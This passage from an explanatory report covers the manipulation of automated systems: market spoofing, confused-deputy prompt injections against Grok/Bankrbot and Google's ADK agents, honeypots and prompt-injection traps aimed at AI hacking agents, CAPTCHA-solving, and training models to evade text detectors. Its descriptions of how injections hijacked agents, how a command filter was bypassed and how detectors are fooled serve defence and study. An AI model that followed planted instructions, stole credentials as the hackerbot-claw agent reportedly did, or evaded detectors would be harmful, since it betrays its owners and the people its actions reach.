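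But the new rule might not have stopped the XRP trade. That purchase came two minutes before the end, and the price was still high enough at settlement for the "up" shares to win. If it stayed high throughout the last minute, the average would have been high too. Averaging makes a manipulator hold the price for longer, which is expensive in a busy market such as Bitcoin but may be affordable in a small one on a weekend.

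### Orders placed to be cancelled

The Polymarket traders changed the result of a bet. Prosecutors compared the Ethereum baits to spoofing, which misleads other traders about demand without changing the result.

An exchange publishes its order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Many trading programs treat a large number of buy orders as a sign that the price will rise. A spoofer who wants to sell can place big buy orders just below the current price and wait for the programs to raise their own offers. The spoofer then sells to the programs and cancels the big orders before anyone accepts them.

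In 2011, Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, used a program to move prices and deceive trading algorithms. It placed a small order that he wanted filled and much larger ones on the other side of the market, which it cancelled within a fraction of a second. He made about $1.4 million in less than three months. In November 2015, a federal jury in Chicago convicted him in the first criminal trial under a ban on spoofing that Congress had passed in 2010. He received a three-year prison sentence.

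A trading program could avoid being spoofed by ignoring the order book. But most orders in it are genuine, so the program would lose useful information about supply and demand every day to avoid an occasional trick.

### Attacks that a computer finds

Coscia's program followed fixed rules, but around 2020 researchers began to search for deceptive orders automatically. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues attacked models that predict price changes from the order book. They looked for small sets of extra orders that would make the prediction wrong, and limited their size to keep the attack cheap.

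An attacker might not need to calculate a new attack for each moment. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2021), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues prepared a single pattern of small changes and added it to market data that arrived later. The pattern fooled three different trading algorithms, and it could work without access to the target's internals. But the tests used recorded data, so they can't show how other traders would have reacted to the false signals, or whether the attacker would have profited after paying for them.

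Regulators look for spoofing by its pattern of orders, and a manipulator can learn to change that pattern. Wang and Wellman (2020) simulated this in *Market Manipulation*. One neural network rewrote a spoofer's orders to look like those of an honest market maker, while a second was trained to distinguish the disguised orders from the honest ones. Wang and Wellman then used a simulated market to measure how much the disguised orders still moved the price. The first network produced orders that looked quite different from the original spoofing, and Wang and Wellman suggest using such examples to train better detectors.

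*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a prediction market in which one trader has far more money than the rest. That trader could move the price in proportion to their share of the money, and how long the distortion lasted depended on how quickly the other traders learned and how much they copied one another.

No real trader lost money in any of these experiments. The real losses, on Polymarket and in Coscia's case, came from much simpler methods that don't require a neural network, such as pushing the price in the last ten seconds or placing a large order and soon cancelling it.

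Newer bots may be vulnerable to other kinds of deception because they use more than prices. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes a surge of AI trading bots on Polymarket that use news and market signals to forecast events. Someone could mislead such a bot with a false news story, without spending money to move prices. If the bot passes the story to a language model, instructions in the text could also hijack the model. Polymarket's public records can't show how often either happens, because they list each account's trades but not the software or news behind them.

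## Agents tricked into giving orders to other agents

The message that circulated among Microsoft's test agents had to hijack each one in turn. An attacker's job is easier when one agent already accepts another's messages as orders, because hijacking or misusing the agent that sends the orders is enough to gain the powers of the agent that follows them.

Tricking one agent into giving orders to another is a version of an old computer security problem called the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program to use authority that they themselves lack. In 2026 the problem appeared in two cases where one AI agent's output became another's command. In the first, a user of the social network X took cryptocurrency worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000. In the second, security researchers found and demonstrated the weakness in a Google software project. Both attacks were carried out by people rather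 than by rival agents.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) dates the incident to 1977. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a protected folder so that it could store usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

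The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate whose authority it was using. The operating system checked only that the compiler was allowed to write to the folder.

A list of forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because some customers had good reasons to write in other folders and someone would have had to update the list for every new sensitive file. Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, which is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Customers would then give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and they could only give it capabilities they already had.

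### How Grok's post became a payment order

Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, answers posts on X. Bankrbot, made by Bankr, is a payment agent that X users can ask in ordinary language to trade or send cryptocurrency. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

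The money in Grok's wallet came from an earlier token launch. In March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new cryptocurrency and launched it through Bankr as DRB, short for DebtReliefBot. As the token's creator, Grok received trading fees in its wallet. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that these fees came to more than $600,000 in about a week.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack of 4 May 2026 in four steps:

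1. The attacker identified a Bankr Club membership token in Grok's wallet, which expanded what the wallet could transfer.
2. The attacker posted an encoded message on X, reportedly in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded it and published the result, a payment order addressed to Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot carried out the order and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address.

The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. The attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

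Grok was in much the same position as the compiler. It was decoding text for a stranger, but whatever it posted could also count as an order from the wallet's owner. Bankrbot correctly identified the account that posted the order but did not establish whose idea the payment was.

### Where the accounts differ

The transfer is on a public ledger, but the attacker's original post is gone, and CryptoSlate could not examine it. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* reports that Grok described the incident as prompt injection. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Bankr gave the same explanation.

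Accounts also differ on the membership token. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave it to Grok's wallet, as does AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* in a similar account. CryptoSlate says only that the wallet held the token before the attack. Both can be true if the attacker sent it in advance. In that case, a stranger could expand a wallet's powers without its owner's consent, which would be a serious flaw even if no chatbot were involved.

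Bankr had already tried to prevent this kind of attack. On the day DRB launched in 2025, another user got Grok to hand over about 4 ether from the same wallet, and Bankr then made its agent ignore all messages from Grok. Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that a later rewrite of the agent left out this block. Cequence, a security company, says that the membership token made it possible to get around the block. The founder is better placed to know, and has little reason to invent a mistake by Bankr's own programmers.

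Estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto values the tokens at nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. Bankr said 80% of the funds had been returned, which would leave about $35,000 missing at that price. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal "bug bounty", a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, which disputed Bankr's account, called the incident theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the token's community had obtained his personal details. It is unclear from the reports what happened to the remaining 20%.

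### A triage agent with a trusted account

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a similar mistake in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building AI agents. Lisichkin's employer, Pillar Security, published the findings on 3 August.

The repository is on GitHub, a website where outsiders can propose changes to a project's code. A triage agent read these proposals, labelled them and posted comments. A second agent with more permissions could review code and follow other requests, but it started only when someone with a trusted account asked for it in a comment.

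The ADK team's mistake was to connect the triage agent to a user account with collaborator status. A bot account with narrow permissions would have been safer. Because the user account was trusted, the triage agent's comments passed the second agent's check. Any outsider who could control what the triage agent wrote could therefore give orders to an agent meant only for the project's own people.

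Lisichkin tested this in a replica Pillar had built. At first the triage agent ignored the planted instructions, because its prompt told it to follow the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once Lisichkin presented the request as a routine step under those guidelines. The second agent then started, and because of a missing setting, it could run any command on its temporary host machine.

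From there, an attacker could take an access token that allowed changes to comments and reviews, but not to code. In the replica, Lisichkin used the token to rewrite a colleague's comment and forge an automated approval, making a proposal appear to have passed a review that never happened. A human maintainer would still have had to merge the proposal into the project's code.

No one is reported to have run the full attack on Google's own repository. But other researchers had already made the real triage agent post text they chose, and Pillar gave Google a log of further injection attempts by other people.

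### The same mistake in a new pair of agents

Soon after Lisichkin's discovery, Google added two more agents to the repository. One automatically analysed problems that outsiders reported, and the other wrote fixes when requests came from a trusted account. The first agent posted from the same trusted account as the triage agent, so an outsider could use it to start the second.

Google had tried to restrict the commands these agents could run, but Lisichkin found several ways around the filter. An attacker could then run other commands and steal the bot account's long-lived access token and a Google Cloud key just by opening a problem report. Lisichkin could not tell from public information whether the token allowed changes to the main code.

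Pillar reported the two findings on 2 and 5 June, and Google accepted each within a day. Pillar confirmed on 2 July that the newer workflows were gone from the repository. Google said on 9 July that it had hardened the repository against the first attack, and on 21 July that it had fixed the second problem.

Google publicly credited Pillar for the first finding but considered it too minor for a financial reward, because an attacker would still have to trick a maintainer into merging the malicious change. It also judged the second finding less severe than it looked, because code passes through another internal import and review before it reaches Google's codebase. Google had not yet decided whether to reward the second finding when Pillar published.

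Lisichkin agrees that such safeguards kept the project from being compromised. But the forged approval was designed to fool the maintainer Google was relying on. Code review also doesn't protect credentials, and in the second case an attacker could have stolen them before anyone looked at a change. Google confirmed that the exposed key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, but only within a project dedicated to managing GitHub.

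### Whether Pillar's case was the first

Pillar calls its discovery the first real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system, which is wrong as a general claim about one agent being used against another. The theft from Grok's wallet took real money on a live service about a month before Pillar contacted Google, and the theft of 4 ether happened more than a year before the Grok theft.

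Pillar may still have been the first to report an attack across a deliberate boundary between public and privileged agents in one repository. Google's agents had such a boundary, whereas Grok and Bankrbot came from different companies. But Lisichkin demonstrated the first attack in a replica, so only the weakness was in production.

Early cases are easy to overlook. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the events of March 2025 as a hazard because its source, a news article, described no actual harm and evidently left out the missing ether.

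### Permission checks outside the model

Both systems checked which account had posted a request, when they should have checked who originated it. Under a safer rule, a request would never gain authority by passing through an agent. Grok's decoded message would then have carried only the authority of the stranger who wrote it, who had no right to spend from the wallet, and a comment planted by an outsider could not have started Google's privileged agent.

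This rule is hard to apply to language models, because nobody can reliably tell whose text led to which part of the output. A cautious system would have to treat anything an agent writes after reading a stranger's text as a possible order from that stranger. But an agent that pays bills has to read invoices from other people, and it would be useless if the system blocked every payment that followed. The system therefore needs a separate way to confirm that the owner wants the payment.

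Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, argue that telling an agent in its prompt to refuse suspicious requests is not a security boundary, because prompt injection can bypass the instruction and a model update can change how well it works. Writing for Google two weeks after Pillar's disclosure, they recommend assuming that an attacker can trick the model and enforcing the agent's limits in ordinary software around the model.

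One example is a customer service agent that issues refunds. Fixed rules outside the model reject a refund larger than the order. Any code the agent writes runs in isolation with no network connection, so it can't send secrets to an attacker. The agent also signs each change to the database with its own cryptographic key, which proves where the change came from.

The signatures alone would not stop a confused deputy. The triage agent wrote the comment that started the privileged agent, so its signature would have been valid. The rule on refund amounts is more useful because it applies no matter who persuaded the agent. Saboo and Dong's demonstration also blocks phrases common in attacks, but an attacker can reword a message.

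Google Cloud has also adopted a system that checks an agent's proposed actions against the user's intent and written rules before the agent carries them out, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. This comes closer to checking who wanted the action, but if a language model does the checking, an attacker can try to mislead that model too.

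After the May theft, Bankr restored a stricter block on Grok. The block stops one known route, but another chatbot that repeats strangers' text could create the same problem. Bankr also pointed to optional controls, including a switch that stops X replies from triggering payments, but these are little help to a wallet like Grok's, which has no one to turn them on.

A limit that applies by default is better for such a wallet. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 per day. At $500 a day, an attacker would need 348 days to move $174,000. A list of approved recipients could have blocked the transfer, but Bankr leaves that setting off by default.

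## Hacking agents and the traps set for them

Google's triage agent was vulnerable because it read text written by strangers. An agent that breaks into computers constantly reads such text too. It runs a command against a machine, reads the reply and uses it to choose the next command. It has to read the replies because it may know little more than the machine's address when it starts. The machine's owner controls the replies and can use them to mislead the agent, stall it or make it reveal what it is.

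Defenders used decoys against human intruders long before language models existed. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate use, so anyone who interacts with it is suspect. If the intruder is a language-model agent, text in the decoy might also hijack it.

### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) described Mantis, a defence that used prompt injection against attacking agents. Mantis added a decoy, such as a file server that let anyone log in, to a vulnerable machine. When an agent broke into the decoy, Mantis hid instructions in its reply that a person at an ordinary screen would not see. Waiting for the break-in confirmed that the visitor was hostile and made the agent easier to steer, because its attack seemed to be working.

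Some of the instructions told the agent to run a command that gave the defender control of the attacker's computer. The rest sent it into a tarpit, a fake file system whose folders never end.

The researchers tested Mantis on three open-source hacking agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent attacked three training machines with easily exploited flaws. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts, depending on the agent, model and machine. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, and Mantis had its intended effect in about 95%. Most of its failures came when an agent botched its attack on the decoy and moved on to the real service.

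Using easy machines made this a fairer test. The best agent failed every time on two harder machines even without Mantis, so its failure there with Mantis would have shown little about whether Mantis works.

The tarpit also raised the attacker's costs, because AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes. Mantis could list thousands of fake folders at every step, using only a simple program to invent them. The agents kept exploring, though a person would have found the lists absurd. The attacker paid for the same lists repeatedly if the agent put its recent results back into every prompt, but much less if it summarised them.

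### Traps made of false information

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques against hacking agents, most of which mislead the agents instead of hijacking them. Only one requires prompt injection. In one of the others, the researchers added a false log entry that the owner had fixed all known flaws, and the agent stopped looking for them. Another exploited the agents' tendency to follow one lead to its end before trying the next. The researchers gave an agent called PentestGPT a file server with 250 nested folders, all with tempting names, and it reached the deepest folder in all 20 trials.

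Three agents were tested with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. A single trap worked 55 to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. Adding a prompt injection usually made a trap less effective, often because the model or its provider's filters detected the manipulation.

The team then planted ten traps on each of 11 training machines and had PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attack each machine three times. It never got in, but this 100% success rate for the defence overstates the traps' effect, because the agent also failed on four of the machines when there were no traps.

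These traps also take far more effort from the attacker than from the defender, who only has to plant some text. One trap led PentestGPT to list more than 2,000 files. The list stayed in its memory, and every later step took 60 times as long.

### Whether the traps work on newer models

Prompt injection has become a much less reliable defence. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attack a decoy server containing a published prompt injection designed to make them name their model. None gave its real name in 30 runs. The agents recognised the injection, and many concluded that the server was a trap. They kept attacking, but told their operators about it. The test differed from the Mantis test, in which the instructions were tailored to what the agent was trying to do.

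Asking for the same information in a more natural way worked far better. When the researchers made the model's name a required field for opening a connection, the agents gave their real model in 14 of 15 runs. No agent treated the field as hostile during the attack.

An attacker can tell an agent to give a false name, and agents with that instruction did so in 92% of runs. But another decoy required them to write short work notes before it released anything valuable, and a classifier still identified the right model from the style of those notes 77% of the time.

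False information can also protect a real system. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a language model read a web application's source code before any attack and planned decoy pages and fake passwords for it. A program then monitored each visitor's requests. If a visitor touched a decoy, or sent a recognisable attack to a part of the site that the plan had marked as risky, all the visitor's later requests went to an isolated copy of the application.

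One attacker was Claude Opus 4.8. The other was ARTEX, an attack program released in July 2026 that criminals and spies were using by late August. These are the numbers of applications that each attacker broke into:

| Attacker | Applications | Real one, no defence | Real one, with decoys | Only the copy, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | not recorded |
| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
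| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The zero in the second row is based on 31 valid runs, since the other nine applications had none. The last column shows that many attacks still worked, but on the wrong target. Planning the decoys for each application typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes.

Roh and colleagues did not test whether simply blocking the same visitors would have protected the applications equally well. One advantage of a copy over blocking is that the attacker may come away with false results. Across two versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in 20 of those 30 it had not broken into anything. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret.

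### Traps beside an open door

A decoy does little if the attacker finds a real flaw first. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had a small language model attack a server that leaked a real access key on a debugging page. The model used the key to steal the protected records and never touched the decoys. AgentTrap, a defence that puts fake entry points next to the real one, had a similar weakness. Roh and colleagues report that it reduced attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

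Ghifiardi then gave another small model 20 attempts under each of three conditions. The model stole the records every time when the leak was open, and never when the leak was closed or a fake key replaced the real one. The fake key also exposed the attacker in 19 of the 20 attempts.

A defender who knows about a flaw should therefore fix it, and can use bait to find out who is looking for it. Mantis and the isolated copy are for flaws that the defender hasn't found yet.

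### Attackers that expect a trap

A careful attacker could filter what its agent reads. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested several protections on PentestGPT. Describing the traps in the agent's prompt cut the traps' success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent then also treated 94% of harmless text as a trap, which left it almost nothing to act on.

A majority vote among several detectors was the best compromise, cutting the traps' success rate to 14% while rejecting 25% of harmless text. The researchers calculate that an agent with this protection would still fall for at least one of ten traps about 78% of the time. This assumes that the agent's response to one trap is independent of its response to the others. An agent that recognises one kind of trap will probably recognise it again, so the true figure could be lower.

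Newer agents can be better at detecting honeypots. In *Rouxii* (2026), adding clues about honeypots to an agent's prompt raised its detection rate from 19% to 97%, with the same models and workflow. The honeypots were open-source and widely used, so an attacker could study them in advance. Decoys made for a single application are probably harder to recognise. In tests by Roh and colleagues, the decoys still worked on attackers that had been told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

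Recognising one trap doesn't always protect an agent from the next. In five of its reports, ARTEX called one item a decoy but presented another planted secret as genuine. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a larger comparison of 21 models with 47 human security testers. The paper concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than on people.

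An agent can also avoid suspicious machines. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) studies agents that consider the chance that a target is a decoy when choosing what to attack. A defender might respond by making real machines look like honeypots.

The Mantis researchers expected attackers to filter out known traps. They argued that attackers would often need a person to supervise the agent, which would make large automated campaigns slower and more expensive.

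### AI attackers in the wild

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) looked for AI attackers on the open internet. They set up a decoy server for the research group Palisade Research, planted prompt injections in it and analysed the timing of visitors' responses. In a few weeks they recorded 800,000 hacking attempts, six of which may have come from AI agents. The project's website later showed more than 16.6 million interactions.

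Six is probably an undercount, because an agent that ignored the injections could be mistaken for an ordinary bot. The same method would probably miss more agents today because models are better at spotting injections. In late 2026, Pasquini, Reworr and their colleagues put a few of their newer decoys online and caught real AI attackers, including one running on DeepSeek-V4.1.

InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) describes a February 2026 campaign by a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw, which called itself an autonomous security research agent powered by Claude Opus. The account exploited automated jobs that projects run on outsiders' contributions. It ran its own code in several projects' jobs and stole credentials. StepSecurity, a security company, reports that the account took full control of the repository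 of Trivy, a security scanner.

One target used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to review proposed changes. The attacker replaced the file containing the project's instructions for the agent. According to Pillar Security, Claude Code recognised the manipulation and refused within 82 seconds. Orca Security also lists this attempt as detected and blocked.

Pillar seems to be wrong in calling this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened. According to a sysdesign-wiki summary of Datadog's account, another Claude-based reviewer blocked an attack on one of Datadog's repositories.

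Both refusals are encouraging, but they don't show how the reviewers would have done against an attacker that kept adjusting its text. In the US government tests described earlier, attacks designed for a specific model worked far more often than already known attacks.

It is also unclear how much of the campaign ran without human help. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* links the campaign to a throwaway account that had tried the same technique a month earlier. Some evidence suggests someone was using the account to prepare for the campaign, but they may instead have been reusing public training material.

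The file planted for Claude Code was also a trap for an agent, this time set by the attacker. Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps* classifies the ways hostile content can manipulate agents, including those doing honest work. It compares protecting agents from such content to making sure that a self-driving car can recognise and reject a tampered road sign.

### Limits on striking back

Mantis could take over the attacker's computer, but its designers tested this only in isolated environments and acknowledged the legal and ethical problems. In many countries, breaking into someone else's computer is a crime even in response to an attack. The attacking computer may also belong to another victim, since attackers often work through machines they have taken over. An attacker can also run its agent in a sealed environment, which leaves the defender little to take over.

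The defender may also mistake a legitimate agent for an attacker. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent had the correct access key but used a fake one it found on the debugging page. The system treated it as an intruder and cut it off. If the system had struck back, it would have attacked a customer. People usually leave a decoy alone if they have no reason to touch it, but a helpful agent may try any key that looks useful.

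For this reason, Ghifiardi recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse. The block in that system lasted 15 minutes and applied to one client. Roh and colleagues' system could not return visitors to the real application, so a customer sent to the copy by mistake would have stayed there. The system never made that mistake in 117 runs with a harmless test program, but the program only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything. Roh and colleagues advise anyone who uses the system to have a way to release visitors from the copy.

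## Bot detectors and the bots that learn to evade them

The login page of a shop or a bank, unlike a decoy, may get mostly honest visitors. The owner has to pick out the bots, which are programs that visit websites automatically. Some are used to try stolen passwords or open accounts in bulk.

A website owner can train a detector on past visits labelled as human or automated. The detector then scores each new visit using signals such as the browser's characteristics and history. A bot maker can send several bots to the site, see which ones get through and build more like them. When the owner notices the new bots, they add them to the training data and retrain the detector, and the bot makers start testing again.

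Bot makers get faster feedback than the owners of bot detectors. A bot maker learns at once whether an attempt worked. A bot that gets through looks like a customer in the detector owner's records, so the owner may discover the mistake only when customers complain about stolen accounts.

### How errors limit a detector

When bots are rare, even an accurate detector can flag as many people as bots. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 visits come from bots, and the detector catches 95% of the bot visits and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It flags 95 bot visits and 99 human visits, so only about 49% of flagged visits come from bots.

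Now suppose the bot makers improve their bots until the detector catches only half of them. The owner could make the detector stricter until it catches 95% again, but it might then flag 3% of people:

| Stage | Bots flagged, of 100 | People flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flagged visits that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| After the bots improve | 50 | 99 | 34% |
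| After the owner makes the detector stricter | 95 | 297 | 24% |

The owner catches as many bots as before but flags three times as many customers. Retraining avoids this only if it gives the detector a better way to tell the new bots from people.

The original detector does much better where bots are common. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) puts bots' share of internet traffic at more than half. If 5,000 of the 10,000 visits came from bots, the detector would flag 4,750 bots and 50 people, and 99% of its flags would be correct.

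A site that blocked every flagged visitor in the first example would turn away 99 customers. It can give them a test instead.

### Tests that machines have learned to pass

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used, starts by scoring the visitor. Trusted visitors pass immediately, and the rest may have to pick out every picture that contains a certain object, such as a fire hydrant.

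Google has changed reCAPTCHA several times as programs learned to pass it. In the first version, people typed distorted text, which researchers' software eventually read with 98% accuracy. Later versions used images and sound clips. In October 2018, Google released a third version that runs in the background and gives each visitor a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means very likely human.

About five months later, Akrout, Feriani and Akrout (2019) reported in *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning* that they had beaten it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards, to train a small neural network to move a mouse pointer. The network scored 0.9, which they counted as passing for human, in 97.4% of 1,000 runs.

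Akrout and colleagues give 2,000 as the batch size for training this attack, meaning the number of examples processed at each update. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA's users, reports 2,000 as the total number of training examples, but the total may have been larger. Akrout and colleagues had not yet tested whether Google would notice the same pattern across many pages, which matters because a detector that compares visits has an advantage over one that judges each visit alone.

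Programs have also become better at solving image tests and cheaper to run. The first two attacks in the table below are earlier work that Sivakorn and Gottlieb describe, and the third is their own. The others come from *CaptchaMind* (2026) and *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), which describe models trained specifically for CAPTCHAs.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Success rate |
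|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA images, 2016 | An image-recognition network, 19 seconds per challenge | 71% of challenges |
| 26 kinds of CAPTCHA, 2025 | GPT-4o, at $0.024 per challenge | 61% of challenges |
| reCAPTCHA images, 2026 | Two free models on an ordinary laptop | 93% of sessions |
| *CaptchaMind*, real-world CAPTCHAs | A model trained with computer-generated puzzles | 71% |
| *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* | An open model with extra training | 84%, up from 39% |

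The studies used different puzzles, so their rates are not directly comparable. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's 93% is also a rate for whole sessions, in which a visitor may face several challenges. Their models solved only 58% of one type of challenge and 43.5% of the other, or about 53% of the mix they collected. If one correct answer were enough to pass and each attempt were independent, a solver with a 53% success rate would pass within three attempts about 90% of the time, and within four about 95%. Repeated attempts also helped the attackers in CAISI's hijacking tests.

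A good detector can still let most bots in if the test it gives them is too easy. In the first example, the detector flagged 95 of the 100 bots. If it gave those 95 an image test that 93% of them could pass, about 88 would get in, along with the five it had missed. For this reason, Sivakorn and Gottlieb call the image test the weakest link in reCAPTCHA's defences. They also beat the test by giving an AI assistant instructions in plain language, so an attacker doesn't need to know how to program.

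Puzzles that require several coordinated actions are harder for AI agents. *HLL* (2026) tested agents on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA. On web pages with added distractions, GPT-5.4 solved five kinds every time but the other five only 22 to 64% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on pages without distractions, though it still made mistakes. Both models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may well do better.

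A new kind of puzzle may stop general-purpose agents for a while, but not an attacker who trains a model on it. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, the model that scored 84% beat GPT-5.4, which scored 57% on the same test. The training data can also be easy to produce. *CaptchaMind* used a program to generate 16,000 labelled puzzles instead of collecting them from websites.

Google and other CAPTCHA makers can't keep making the tests harder, because people have to pass them too. *CaptchaMind* cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best agents solved about 40% of puzzles, far below human performance. But *Dazed & Confused* values the time people have spent on reCAPTCHA at $6.1 billion or more in wages, and recommends abandoning the image version. Even simple challenges make a significant share of legitimate users give up, according to Sivakorn and Gottlieb.

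### Training a model to fool text detectors

Schools and publishers use another kind of detector to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. These detectors have the same base-rate problem. If few students use a model to write their essays, many of the essays a detector flags will be the students' own work.

An evader can train a model to write text that is harder to detect. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes training Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, on pairs of texts so that they learned to write more like the preferred text in each pair. The detectors' performance then fell by an average of 5 percentage points on scientific abstracts from both models, and by as much as 35 points on news text from Llama.

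Text that fools a detector doesn't necessarily look human to a person. After training, Gemma's text was harder for detectors to recognise than Llama's, but easier for human judges to recognise. The Go exploiter had a similar limitation, since a novice could defeat the strategy it used to beat KataGo. People could therefore catch some text that detectors miss, but reading every text would take far more time.

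Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023) found in *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots* that retraining a detector on an attacker's new text can fail. Their attacker could see the detector's output and its human reference texts. With a reasonable budget, the attacker evaded the detector and also prevented it from learning to recognise the attacker's text, even when every example was correctly labelled.

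That experiment is stronger evidence in the evaders' favor than one successful attack, because it includes the defender's response. But it dates from 2023, and a real evader may not have the same access to the detector. In most of the other experiments, the detector's owner had no chance to respond, so the results show how badly a detector can perform before anyone repairs it, but not which side would be ahead after several rounds of attack and repair. The simulation of disguised spoofing described earlier trained both sides, but in an artificial market.

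### Amazon v. Perplexity

A bot can pass for human without bad intent. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose built-in assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place an order.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 after trying unsuccessfully to stop Comet, Perplexity's AI assistant, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet's requests looked like ordinary browsing, that Comet didn't identify itself as an AI agent, and that Perplexity ignored several demands to stop. It also said Comet put customers' data at risk by sending private account information to Perplexity's servers.

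Perplexity replied that people should be free to use their own assistants. It also claimed that Comet keeps login details only on the user's device, and that Amazon cares more about showing shoppers ads and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon accounts until the case was decided. She found that Comet probably needed Amazon's permission, even if the account holder had agreed. An appeals court put the order on hold before it could take effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), although *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's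 AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) says the order kept Comet out of Amazon.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the western United States, cancelled the order on 4 August. Its decision depended on how the assistant works. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the page. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

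Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the court considered this evidence of harm weak and abstract. Project Deal suggests that the risk is real and that users may not notice it, although the user rather than Amazon would lose money from a worse price.

The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Amazon can still bring claims based on its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in a comment on Kieran McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. The judges had worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users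 criminally liable.

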